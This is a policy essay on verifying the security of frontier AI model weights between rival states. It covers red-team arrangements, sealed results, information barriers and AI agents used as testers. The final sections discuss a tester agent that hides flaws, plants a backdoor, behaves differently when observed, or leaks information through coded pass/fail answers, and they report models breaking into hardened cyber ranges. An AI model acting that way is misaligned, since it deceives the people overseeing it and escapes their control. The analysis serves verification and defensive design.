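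At China's first Tianfu Cup hacking contest, in November 2018, the Qihoo 360 researcher Qixun Zhao won the top prize of $200,000 for a chain of exploits that took control of fully updated iPhones, according to the MIT Technology Review excerpt in Slashdot's *How China Turned a Prize-Winning iPhone Hack Against the Uyghurs*. The following year, Google's researchers found a small group of hacked websites that attacked any iPhone whose owner visited them. Apple later confirmed a campaign of about two months against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Those two months ran from just after the contest until Apple's fix, according to Techdirt's *Chinese Government's Hacker Competition Is Being Used To Find Exploits* (2021).

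The evidence here is stronger than in the SharePoint case. Google and Apple documented use of the exploit before the patch, and American officials told MIT Technology Review that it came from the contest. But the public evidence does not establish how it got from Zhao to the hackers. Zhao denied any involvement and told the magazine that he could not remember who had received the code. He also suggested that the attackers probably used it after the patch, which contradicts what Google and Apple found.

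Zhao demonstrated a flaw that the manufacturer was certain to fix, in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. Someone still exploited it in the two months before the fix. A rival state could use a hidden path to a frontier model's weights without such a deadline, because the developer would not know to close it.

### Source code in Russian clean rooms

Russian inspectors have come close to a rival's secret material, and no one could show that harm followed. Russia asks to review the source code of certain foreign security products before allowing them onto its market, with the stated purpose of checking that foreign spies have not hidden a way in. One of the two reviewing agencies is the FSB, the security service that the US government blames for the 2014 theft of data from 500 million Yahoo accounts.

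A Reuters investigation, published in Fortune as *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017), found that the Russian agency FSTEC approved 13 Western products after source code reviews between 1996 and 2013, then carried out 28 reviews in the next three years. Cisco, IBM, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and McAfee let reviewers read their code only in "clean rooms", secure facilities where nobody can copy or alter it. Cisco first checked that the code would not expose flaws that hackers could use.

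Six current and former US officials told Reuters that they were suspicious of Russia's motives, but none could name a hack that the reviews had made possible. This is only slightly reassuring, because a victim rarely learns how an attacker first found a flaw. A reviewer can also remember useful ideas after leaving a clean room.

Symantec, which makes antivirus software, refused to let one of the laboratories see its code because the laboratory was not independent enough of the Russian government, and lost approval to sell some of its business products in Russia. Microsoft had let the Chinese government review its source code since at least 2003, but says that nobody has visited its review centres in China since 2019 and that they closed long ago. Companies seem to accept a rival state's inspectors while the market is worth it. A state would be risking its most capable models, and could not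 expect sales in return.

### The Huawei centre in Britain

A British security agency learned of many flaws in a Chinese company's products and, as far as the public record shows, got them fixed. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010 to examine the telecoms equipment that Huawei sold to British phone networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre. Its staff, 39 at the end of 2019, needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired its oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

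According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, from 2012 the centre sent each finding to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. This rule leaves the verifier little choice about whether to tell the host. When a flaw was of national significance, however, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while British networks protected themselves, and it did so in 2019.

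In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's equipment for fixed-line connections. Phone companies had to take what the board called extraordinary action, and Huawei's first repair introduced another major problem. The NCSC made the company rewrite the code. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed these and every other flaw the centre had reported, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The NCSC did not know of anyone exploiting the 2019 flaws in the UK.

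Fixing individual flaws did not make Huawei better at avoiding them. The board saw no overall improvement in the company's software quality during 2020. After ten years of testing by people with full access to the source code, the board's recent reports offered only "limited assurance."

The centre is good evidence that a suspicious state can find flaws and hand them over, but Britain had an unusually strong reason to do so. Its own phone networks ran on the equipment, so any flaw it kept quiet about left those networks vulnerable. A forgotten test account at a foreign AI developer does not put the state that finds it at risk in the same way. The reports also cover only the UK. Ernst & Young's annual audit checked that the centre was independent of Huawei, not what British intelligence did with the findings. GCHQ could in principle have used a flaw against Huawei equipment in another country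 before the fix arrived there. There is no evidence that it did, but the public reports could not show it either way.

### Whether the test is still worth having

A host could still reasonably accept a rival's test. The rival's intelligence service is probably trying to get in anyway, and it would not tell the host what flaws it found. The test therefore harms the host only if it gives the rival more knowledge than ordinary spying would. In return, the host can watch a foreign service work on its systems, with every connection recorded, and learns about at least the flaws that the verifier finds it convenient to report. If the verifier reaches the weights even with second-rate methods, the host learns of a serious weakness that it badly needed to know about.

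The case against such testing is that the rival would learn much more than it could by spying, since a tester, unlike a spy, gets a scope document and permission to make mistakes. An authorised test also provides cover for an unauthorised one, because defenders who see a strange connection during those weeks may assume that it belongs to the exercise. The rival would also leave knowing every flaw it found, including any it did not report, and the host can fix only the flaws it knows about.

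The verifier's incentive to report honestly depends largely on how far its own models lag behind the host's. A state whose models are already as good gains little by stealing the weights, so their value in the sum above shrinks and honest reporting becomes the better policy. A state that is a year or two behind has much more to gain from staying silent about the weaknesses it finds. Sabotage complicates this, since a state that is level with its rival might still want to be able to corrupt or delete the other's weights in a crisis.

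For a host with a clear lead, letting the rival's own team test the working system looks like a bad deal. The Huawei rule of telling everyone about findings at once would improve it, but only if someone other than the verifier sees the findings as the testers make them. This could be host staff who sit beside the team and keep a copy of everything, or testers from a third country.

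## Handing the test to neutral parties

A neutral tester is a red team that answers to neither the host nor the verifier. If the team has no use for the weights itself, it has little reason to leave a flaw out of its report. Using a neutral team also keeps the verifier's intelligence service out of the host's network. But the host has to trust the testers not to leak information to the verifier, and the verifier has to trust that they really tried to get in.

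An agreement would have to settle who picks the testers, who keeps their notes, who tells the host what to fix, and how much the verifier is told. Bank regulators in the European Union have already answered most of these questions, but for tests in which the testers, regulators and banks are all on the same side.

### How the EU tests its banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on the computer security of financial firms, requires the most important banks, payment companies and exchanges to let a red team attack their live systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details and follows TIBER-EU, a testing framework from the European Central Bank.

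The bank appoints a control team, as small as possible, to run the test. Only this team, the bank's top management, the testers, the regulator and an outside company that studies likely attackers know about the test, and they use a code name for it where they can. The staff who defend the network are not told. If they catch the testers, the control team keeps the alarm from spreading, and the regulator has to approve any plan to continue the test in secret.

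The bank hires the testers but must show the regulator that they qualify. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each. Together they must have worked on at least five earlier tests, and they must supply at least five references and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. The act itself, in a copy that the law firm Hannes Snellman publishes, also requires testers to have certification or a formal code of conduct, and an independent assurance that they protect the bank's confidential information. A bank may use its own staff for some tests but must bring in outsiders for every third test.

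| Stage | Time in the EU rules |
|---|---|
| The bank sends the regulator a project plan | Within 3 months of the regulator's notice |
| The bank lists the functions that the testers may attack | Within 6 months of the notice |
| The outside company studies likely attackers | Typically about 4 weeks |
| The testers attack the working systems | At least 12 weeks |
| The testers write their report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack |
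| The defenders write theirs, and both sides replay the attack | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
| The bank sends a summary and a repair plan | Within 8 weeks of the regulator accepting both reports |

A test that used all of this time would take about 60 weeks, and the regulator's approvals would add to that. An AI developer may well have moved on to another model by then, so a treaty would probably need shorter deadlines for the paperwork. The 12 weeks of attack are harder to cut, because testers get stuck even with that much time. The control team can then give them a "leg-up", such as a login or a piece of information, to help them reach the next stage.

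The rules on findings are perhaps the most useful part for a treaty. The testers report to the control team, which passes the report to the defenders and the regulator. The regulator can ask for a version without sensitive information, meaning anything an attacker could readily use, so it can supervise the repairs without holding a file that would help someone attack the bank. At the end, it gives the bank an attestation that must include the dates of the test, the functions in scope and the documents the regulator examined, but need not include whether the testers got in.

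Two of the rules would not work between rivals. First, a verifier would be unlikely to accept testers picked and paid by the host, even with a right of veto. Second, when a bank operates in several EU countries, their authorities can observe the test and then receive the summary report, which covers the testers' attack paths and the weaknesses they found. EU governments can accept this because they are allies, but a rival with observer status would learn much of what it could learn by carrying out the attack itself.

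### A team from a third country

The simplest replacement is a team from a third government. The host and the verifier would each list the countries they could accept, then together choose one on both lists. That country's government would propose perhaps ten testers, and either state could reject any of them without giving a reason, as states can already do with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

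A small control team at the developer, like the one at a bank, would know about the test. The testers would keep their notes on their own computers in a locked room at the host's site and tell the control team about each flaw on the day they found it. This is close to the rule at the Huawei centre in Britain. After the attack, the testers' government would tell the verifier what the test had covered and give the agreed answer, which might be only pass or fail. Once the host had fixed the flaws, the testers would destroy their notes while the host watched.

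A neutral government already has vetted staff and secure communications, so it could start testing fairly soon. But if the verifier would want to steal a model, nearly anyone else would too, and a country with first-rate hackers probably has AI ambitions of its own. The best candidate might be a country without enough chips to run a stolen model, although it could still sell or trade one. It would also need to be able to resist pressure from the verifier, which could threaten its exports to get the testers' notes.

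### A standing international team

Instead of borrowing testers, the two states could set up an agency that employs its own. They would jointly appoint a director, who would hire the testers, and either state could object. The testers' contracts could include a clause from the Digital Operational Resilience Act. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, the independent experts who advise on the oversight of banks' technology suppliers may not seek or take instructions from any member state's government.

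The agency's test manager would tell the host what to fix, and the director would send the agreed result to both governments at the same time. The agency would keep the notes because its testers would need them to check the repairs later. It would test developers in both countries with the same methods, so its testers would improve with practice and each state would know that its rival had faced an equally hard test.

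The agency's archive is the obvious weakness, because after a few years it would hold maps of the best-guarded AI sites in both countries, and a single theft could expose all of them. The agency could delete each file after the repairs, but its testers would then start almost from nothing the next time.

Gaining access to sites is another problem for any international body. The EU authorities that oversee banks' technology suppliers can inspect a site outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authority raises no objection. Otherwise they work from whatever documents they have and record what they could not check. A treaty on weight security would need a stronger rule, such as counting a refusal as a failed test.

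### A team whose members each see a part

A mixed team would divide the knowledge among its testers, so the states would not have to find people they both trust completely. Each state would name some of the testers and could reject some of the other's, and a neutral coordinator would sort them into three groups. One group would try to get into the network from outside. Another would start inside with an ordinary employee's login and try to reach the weights. The last would start at the weight store and try to get a dummy file out without setting off an alarm. The control team would give the last two groups their starting access, which the EU calls a "leg-up".

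Each group would keep its own notes and report its findings directly to the host. Only the host and the coordinator would see all three sets of findings. The coordinator would work out whether the findings together form a complete access path and pass the agreed answer to the verifier.

Splitting the testers into groups that each see only part of the attack path makes the team much harder to corrupt. Suppose there are nine testers and an intelligence service has a 5% chance of recruiting any one of them. If all nine see everything, the chance that the service recruits at least one is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. If they work in three groups of three, the service needs a recruit in every group to learn the whole path, and the chance of that is (1 − 0.95³)³, or about 0.3%. The 5% is invented and real recruitments would not be independent, but the gap is so large that the exact number hardly matters.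 The service would still learn something from one or two recruits, and the coordinator, who knows everything, would be the most valuable person to recruit.

But a divided team can miss weaknesses that cross the boundary between groups. The attack on the imaginary developer described earlier worked because an automated program could both read the weights and write to the monitoring records. The group inside the network would find that the program can read the weights, and the group at the weight store would notice that the records leave the building every day. Neither would have much reason to connect the two facts. The coordinator might, but would need to be as good a hacker as the testers.

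### How neutral parties have failed

All three arrangements depend on someone staying neutral for years under pressure from two of the world's best intelligence services. Flaw-reporting laws like China's can be enough to prevent that neutrality, but the better-known failures involve spies.

In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines for governments, in 1970. The agencies rigged many of the machines so that they could read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought from the company. The Germans left in the 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. Later in 2020 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993.

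Switzerland's neutrality was part of Crypto AG's appeal, so the case is a warning against choosing testers by nationality. However, the Soviet Union and China never bought its machines, apparently because they suspected Western influence. The states that would sign an agreement on model weights would be similarly suspicious, so they are more likely to reject a tester that is neutral than to trust one that only pretends to be.

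The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors check that states have given up chemical weapons, is much like the standing team described above. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside its headquarters, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network in the boot of their hired car. At the time the OPCW was examining the nerve agent used on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. The Dutch government expelled the men and in October published the details, including their plan to travel on to Spiez, Switzerland, where a laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW. Russia called the trip routine.

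Russia targeted the OPCW despite being a member. The Dutch intelligence service caught the men, with British help. A custodian of test results would need a host country with an equally capable counterintelligence service, and that service would be well placed to read the files itself.

FireEye, the American security company that then owned Mandiant, had skilled defenders, but in December 2020 it announced that hackers working for a state had stolen the programs its red teams used to test customers and had also looked for information about its government clients. The company said none of the tools contained a zero-day exploit, and it published more than 300 countermeasures to help others detect them. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the wider campaign, which spread through a tampered update to network software from SolarWinds.

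FireEye could limit the damage from the theft of its tools because they worked against everyone, so it could publish defences for anyone to install. If someone stole a map of one developer's network, nobody could publish a countermeasure. The custodian could only warn the developer, and only if it had noticed the theft.

### Controls on the testers and their notes

AI developers already face a milder form of this problem when they let outside evaluators, who do not try to break into the company, test their models for dangerous abilities. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, rates the security risks of giving these evaluators different kinds of access to closed models. The ratings are expert judgement from three workshops and consultations,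 involving 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

The report found some risk in every kind of access, even for evaluators who only type questions, and the most in permission to change a model's internals. Access to the computers that run the model is closest to a penetration test, and its risk of model theft was rated only medium. The greater worry is that somebody else will use the evaluator's access, since the high ratings went to stolen logins and to access that continues after the job is over. The report describes this continuing access as hardest to detect and revoke on this type of system.

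Giving outside parties access has led to leaks before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. In August 2025 Google reported that hackers had stolen login tokens from a chatbot made by the software company Salesloft and used them to copy large amounts of data from customer databases that other companies had connected to the chatbot.

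Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, records of every session, vetting of staff, and a check on the evaluator's own security before the work starts. A host could carry out most of these measures without trusting anyone else. But expiring logins do little about passwords that a red team steals during a test, so the EU rule requiring testers to report every compromised account and delete the passwords would also have to apply. Hurel and colleagues also found that no shared international standard for outside access existed when they wrote, so two rival states would have to negotiate their own.

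The notes still have to be stored somewhere. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre controlled by a third country or an international body. Both states would inspect the hardware and monitor it afterwards, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Each state might keep the right to wipe or destroy every storage device. Having several such centres in different countries would stop any one country from extracting concessions by threatening a shutdown.

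The proposed centre would check records of how a state trains and uses AI, without showing them to the other side. Testers could use it to write and store their reports, but the attack has to go through the developer's own network. Harack and colleagues say the main technical obstacle is a set of security problems with no publicly known robust solution, citing RAND's report on model weights. The place where the test results are stored would face the same attackers as the weights do.

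One advantage of a neutral centre that only does verification work is that it could stay largely or wholly disconnected from outside networks. But test notes are much easier to steal than weights. At a transfer rate that would take months to copy a model, a 20-page report could be copied in less than a second.

Harack and colleagues also worry about what human assessors will remember, since an operator can provably wipe a computer's memory but not a person's. They suggest letting assessors send out only a yes or no for each judgement, perhaps by a flag visible from outside the building. Afterwards, the assessors might be barred for some years from working for any state or leading AI company. The strictest version would have them live and work for years at an offline site that the host has checked. Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most cases, but possibly worth it if the agreement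 would otherwise collapse. Assessors could also see the most sensitive material early in their term and spend the restricted years on less sensitive work.

A penetration tester would probably need stricter controls than an assessor, who reads what the host provides. The tester has practised breaking in and could do it again.

### Finding people who are good enough

A ban on later employment would also deter the best candidates, who are few. Most people who have spent years breaking into well-defended targets work or have worked for the intelligence services of a few large powers. A neutral team that excludes them would be roughly as good as a commercial security firm. The EU's minimum of three experienced people and 12 weeks is sensible for testing a bank, but probably too little to imitate an intelligence service. The European Commission expected trouble with recruitment, since its rules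 let banks hire testers who don't meet every requirement if the banks show that qualified testers are unavailable and take extra precautions.

Leg-ups would help a weaker team, but like an assumed breach, they may leave the outer defences untested. Hiring retired intelligence officers would raise the skill level, but both states would wonder whether the officers still worked for their former agencies. The verifier could lend its own exploits to the neutral team, but the host or the neutral country might then obtain them.

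AI may close part of the gap, because commercial models can now build working exploits, but not everyone can use the strongest ones. Hurel and colleagues describe a programme, launched by OpenAI in February 2026, that vets security researchers before giving them more permissive models for defensive work. A neutral team might therefore need an American company's approval to do its job properly, and in a test between the United States and China, that company could be the one being tested.

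The mixed team looks the most promising for an agreement between great powers, because it is the only one of the three options that can use the verifier's own specialists. Those specialists could handle the outermost stage of the test, where they would learn least about the weights, but the host would have to accept that they might withhold some of what they find.

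## Sealed results and testers that can be erased

Whichever team attacks the host's systems, an agreement can call for a sealed result, meaning that the verifier learns only an agreed part of the outcome, such as pass or fail. Sealing hides the findings from people who would otherwise read the report, but the testers still remember what they found, such as a forgotten account that could read the weights. If the verifier's own hackers do the testing, sealing only keeps the findings from its diplomats.

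Sealing the results makes sense if the testers are neutral and keep quiet, or if the tester is a machine whose memory the host can erase afterwards. Scientists built something similar for nuclear warheads in 2000, and AI models are now good enough at hacking that an erasable tester is worth considering for computer networks.

### Four ways to seal a report

| Seal | What goes in | What the verifier gets | What still leaks |
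|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | All the findings | One word | A fail reveals that a way in exists |
| Escrow | The full report, locked | Agreed parts, after repairs or a deadline | Facts that repairs don't change, or everything if the keyholders collude |
| Commitment | The full report and a random number | A short code at once, and perhaps some pages later | Whatever pages someone opens |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A working exploit and the program it attacks | Proof that the exploit works | Which program has a flaw |

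For a pass-or-fail result, the states would first have to define a fail, for instance as the testers getting a dummy file of the right size out of the network within 12 weeks. Even a result this simple could help an intelligence service choose a target. If it can mount a serious operation against only one of four developers, and three pass and one fails, it knows which one to attack. The timing of a fail also reveals information, because a fail on the fourth day of a 12-week test means that the way in was easy to find.

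The neutral team should therefore announce every result on a date fixed in advance, preferably after the host has had time to make repairs. A fail would then mean that the host had not made the repairs in time. This protects the host well, but the verifier could no longer distinguish a site that was secure all along from one that was easy to break into a month earlier.

**Escrow** means that a third party holds something until the others have met agreed conditions. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, does something similar without a third party. It normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if no patch exists. Under a treaty, the neutral team would give the host its findings immediately and encrypt a copy for the verifier. It could split the key into three shares, for the host, the verifier and a custodian, so that any two shares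 open the file. A thief who robbed the custodian could not read the report. If the host ignored the repair deadline, the verifier and the custodian could open the report without the host's share.

The custodian could open the sealed results early if the verifier put enough pressure on the custodian's government. Even a release made as agreed, after the repairs, would reveal the suppliers, staff routines and building layout that the host can't quickly change. The states should probably release only the list of flaws and the repair dates, and destroy the rest unopened.

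An encrypted report also has to stay secure for as long as its contents matter, because someone could copy it now and keep it until the encryption failed. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that the latest AI discoveries, and possible progress in quantum computing, pose a "significant threat" to the protection of important data, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

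A **cryptographic commitment** lets the testers keep their findings secret while making any later change detectable. They add a long random number to the report and run both through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The verifier gets the string on the day the test ends. If the testers later change even a comma, the report will no longer match the string.

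Without the random number, the verifier could hash the words "pass" and "fail" itself and see which one matches. If the random number is long enough, a great many possible reports fit the same string, so even a future codebreaker should be unable to tell which one is right. But a codebreaker who broke the hash function could help a dishonest tester swap in another report that produces the same string.

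*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses commitments to check what AI data centres compute. The verifier first receives only signed hashes of the records. It can later ask the host to put a random sample of those records into a closed environment, which releases an answer in an agreed format. The same method could check whether a neutral team had done its work.

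Hashing a log proves only that it has not changed since the testers filed it, not that it was true. Suppose the testers file 200 session logs, hash each one the same evening, and fake ten of them on days when they did nothing. An evaluator then compares randomly chosen logs with the host's own network records. Opening 20 logs gives about a 66% chance of finding at least one fake, and opening 40 gives about 90%. But the evaluator has to read the logs to check them, which adds another person who knows something about the network.

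### Proving that an exploit exists

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a software flaw, the statement is roughly "I know an input that makes this program break". Publishing a flaw puts the software's users at risk, but if an analyst tells only the maker, the maker may ignore it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the analyst can show everyone that the flaw is real and keep the exploit secret. To address this problem, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, produced such proofs for flaws in old versions of important programs, including Heartbleed, which leaked data from the encryption software OpenSSL.

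To make the proof, the analyst translates the program into a fixed network of additions and multiplications, called an arithmetic circuit. The analyst then runs the secret input through the circuit and produces a short proof that the program ended in a state it should never reach. The other side can check the proof in milliseconds, even if the computation took hours, according to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026). Each application traditionally needed its own handmade circuit, which was slow to build and easy to get wrong.

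Newer tools called *zero-knowledge virtual machines* can run ordinary programs and produce the proof automatically. They are most advanced for blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how an analyst could prove that a series of transactions exploits a flaw, for example by draining an account, while publishing only summaries of the ledger before and after. It also warns that a short proof doesn't necessarily keep the underlying data secret, so designers have to build in that protection separately.

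The proof is only as reliable as the software that makes and checks it. In *00*, Nguyen (2022) found a flaw in the code of a widely discussed proof system that let an attacker forge a proof every verifier would accept. The attack worked because anything multiplied by zero is zero. The 2026 work on virtual machines looks for similar gaps, so the tools probably still contain some. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup plan, to use if they mature.

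For a treaty test, the bigger problem is that the statement being proved has to be about something both sides can identify. Heartbleed met this condition because it was in public code. The imaginary developer's access path ran through a private network, a programmer who gave away a password and a badly guarded supplier, and the programmer's behaviour can't be written as a circuit. A neutral team could use a proof to stop the host denying a flaw in a particular program, but not to show that a whole site is secure, because proving that one way in exists doesn't rule out others.

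Even a proof that reveals little may reveal too much, because once people know which program has a vulnerability, they can use AI models to look for it.

### Totals from nuclear plants

The testers could combine the results from all sites instead of sealing each one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this with its tests of nuclear power plants. A trained team normally attacks each plant with mock weapons once every three years and tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor. Plant staff know the date beforehand, partly because a second shift of guards has to protect the site from real attackers during the test.

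The commission tells Congress each year how many exercises it held and in how many the attackers simulated destroying everything they needed to. It does not publish which plants failed or how the attackers got in. When an exercise exposes a serious weakness, the inspectors stay until the plant has at least a temporary fix.

Reporting only totals makes it hard to tell which site failed, because the country has more than 50. It would give AI developers very little protection. If a treaty covered four developers and the testers announced one failure, a thief choosing at random would have a 25% chance of picking the one that failed, and an intelligence service would probably do better.

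The totals are also convincing only if the public trusts the commission. Even within the United States, the choice of attackers was disputed, because in 2004 the industry hired Wackenhut to supply them, a security company that also guarded many of the plants.

### Finding one weak component among 32

Pass or fail looks like the safest answer to give a rival. But a verifier that can order many tests can combine the answers.

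Suppose the imaginary developer's security depends on 32 components, such as servers, accounts and connections to suppliers, and that exactly one has a usable weakness. For each test, the verifier chooses a group of components. The neutral team reports "fail" if it finds the weakness in that group and "pass" if not, and says nothing more.

The verifier numbers the components from 0 to 31 and writes each number as five binary digits. The first test covers the 16 components whose first digit is 1, the second covers the 16 whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the results are fail, pass, fail, fail, pass, the weak component is 10110, or number 22. Each result halves the number of possible components, from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Five tests are therefore always enough to find the weak component, even though the verifier learns only whether each test passed or failed.

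A verifier that already suspects one component needs to order only two tests, one on everything and one on everything except that component. If the first result is a fail and the second is a pass, the suspicion was right.

Real testers miss things, but this only partly protects the host. Suppose the team finds the weakness 80% of the time when it is in the group and never raises a false alarm. The weak component is in half of the groups on average, so each answer is right 90% of the time. With five answers, the verifier would identify the right component about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and could repeat the tests to be surer.

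An agreement could require every test to cover the whole site, which works better than limiting the number of tests. The verifier then has no groups to compare, and a second fail adds almost nothing to the first. If the verifier can choose which group to test, one test leaves 16 suspects and two leave eight, which is already a useful start for a thief.

The verifier could still compare results over time. If the host changes one supplier and then passes the next test, a verifier that noticed the change learns which connection was weak. The host should therefore make repairs in batches, and perhaps replace a few things that were working.

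### Information barriers for warheads

Inspectors could measure a container's radiation to confirm that it holds a nuclear warhead, but the measurements would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier solves this by putting the instrument and a computer in a closed system that shows only an agreed answer, so the inspectors never see the measurements and can't leak them.

In August 2000 American scientists demonstrated such a system to a Russian delegation at the Los Alamos laboratory, in an event called the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration. The system measured a classified plutonium weapon component in a sealed container. It checked six properties, including whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded an agreed amount, and showed only a red or green light for each. The scientists could also run it on unclassified plutonium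 with the data visible, so that visitors could see that the lights worked.

The barrier has to satisfy both sides. The host worries that the box secretly stores or transmits its measurements, so it wants to build the box itself. The inspector worries that a box built by the host will show green whatever is inside the container. Once the box has measured a real warhead, the host can't let the inspector take the box home to check it.

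Britain and Norway began working together on this problem in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain could not legally show it how to make one, so they practised with a radioactive cobalt source instead of plutonium. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing a nuclear-armed host and the British playing inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. They also developed an information barrier together, so neither side had to accept a design it had not seen.

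Random selection can add to this trust. Suppose the host builds ten identical boxes, and the inspector randomly picks one to use and four others to take apart. If the host rigs two boxes, the number that gives it the best odds, there is about an 11% chance that the inspector uses one rigged box without finding the other. There is a 67% chance that the inspector finds at least one rigged box among the four taken apart.

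Neither the American system nor the British-Norwegian one has been used under a treaty. A warhead test is also easier in one way, since it compares a fixed property with a threshold, while a penetration test is an open-ended search whose result depends on how well the tester looked. A box with a light can't carry out that search, but an AI model might be able to.

### An AI agent inside the host's building

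An AI agent is a model that uses software tools and takes many steps on its own. If the verifier's agent did the attacking, no person from the verifier's side would need to see the network. There seems to be no published design for such a treaty tester, so the following outline combines Cankaya's proposal for checking AI computations with ordinary penetration testing:

1. The verifier delivers the agent's files and a hash of them.
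2. Both sides inspect the computers that will run the agent, and the host installs the files. The verifier's engineers check that the hash still matches.
3. The host gives the agent a starting point, such as an ordinary employee's login, and records everything it sends and receives.
4. The agent attacks for an agreed period.
5. The host gets the full findings, and the verifier gets one word on a fixed date.
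6. Both sides watch as the host erases the agent.

The host would want to inspect the agent first. The host's engineers could read the code and written instructions, but nobody can yet rule out hidden behaviour in a model by examining its billions of weights. The verifier might have trained its agent to leave the most useful flaws out of its results or to install a backdoor. The host can test the agent on practice networks, but an agent that behaves well there may behave differently on the real site.

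The verifier also has secrets to protect. Other states want to steal first-rate hacking models, and the verifier would be handing its model's weights to the state whose promises it is checking. Using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, would remove this worry and let both sides study the same files. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices for verification, and the verifier could similarly keep its plan of attack secret until the test starts. Its methods would not stay secret afterwards, because the host would have recorded them.

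It is harder to stop the agent from sending information home than to stop a warhead detector from doing so. A detector can work without any connection, but the agent has to reach the host's network, which is probably connected in some way to the outside world. If the agent finds a way to get the weights out, it can send its own notes the same way. The imaginary developer's monitoring records would have carried a message as easily as a model. AI agents have already escaped from simpler test environments.

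The host could disconnect the site from the internet during the test. This closes most of the routes, but the agent then can't test whether anyone notices data leaving. The host could instead pass all outgoing traffic through a checkpoint that lets only the dummy file through. Security would then depend mainly on the checkpoint, and the agent would be looking for a way around it.

A dishonest agent could leak information through the agreed answer by choosing "pass" or "fail" according to a code arranged in advance. One answer conveys very little, but ten could convey any of 1,024 messages, enough to name the make of a router. This is another reason to ask for only one answer per site.

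### How well AI models attack networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most useful measurements of whether an AI agent could do this kind of testing. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI models try to break into them. One range, The Last Ones, requires a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a later range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

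Those networks were weakly defended, and the designers had planted the vulnerabilities. In Zero Energy, a network for a fictional company doing sensitive research, the designers added much stronger protection and planted no vulnerabilities. Two OpenAI models still broke in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

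The newer Astra model took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while the older one took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for the newer model, perhaps for its fastest run. The models received a goal but no method, and they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

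The result is impressive but says little about a defended site. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which a treaty tester would do too. The other caveats matter more:

- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team watched the network or responded.
- A mistake in a router's settings let the models start further inside than AISI intended, though without a login.
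- One of Windows' main protections for stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old systems that accumulate in a company.
- The goal was to recover the stored form of one administrator's password, which is far smaller than a set of model weights.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better tools or human guidance could improve it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said it is not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

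The biggest gap for weight security is the lack of defenders, because an agent that takes over a network in 15 hours but sets off every alarm might never get a large file out. Zero Energy did not measure detection time. The attack on the imaginary developer began by tricking staff into giving up a password, and Zero Energy had no staff to trick. AISI plans to test the range with starting points both inside and outside the network.

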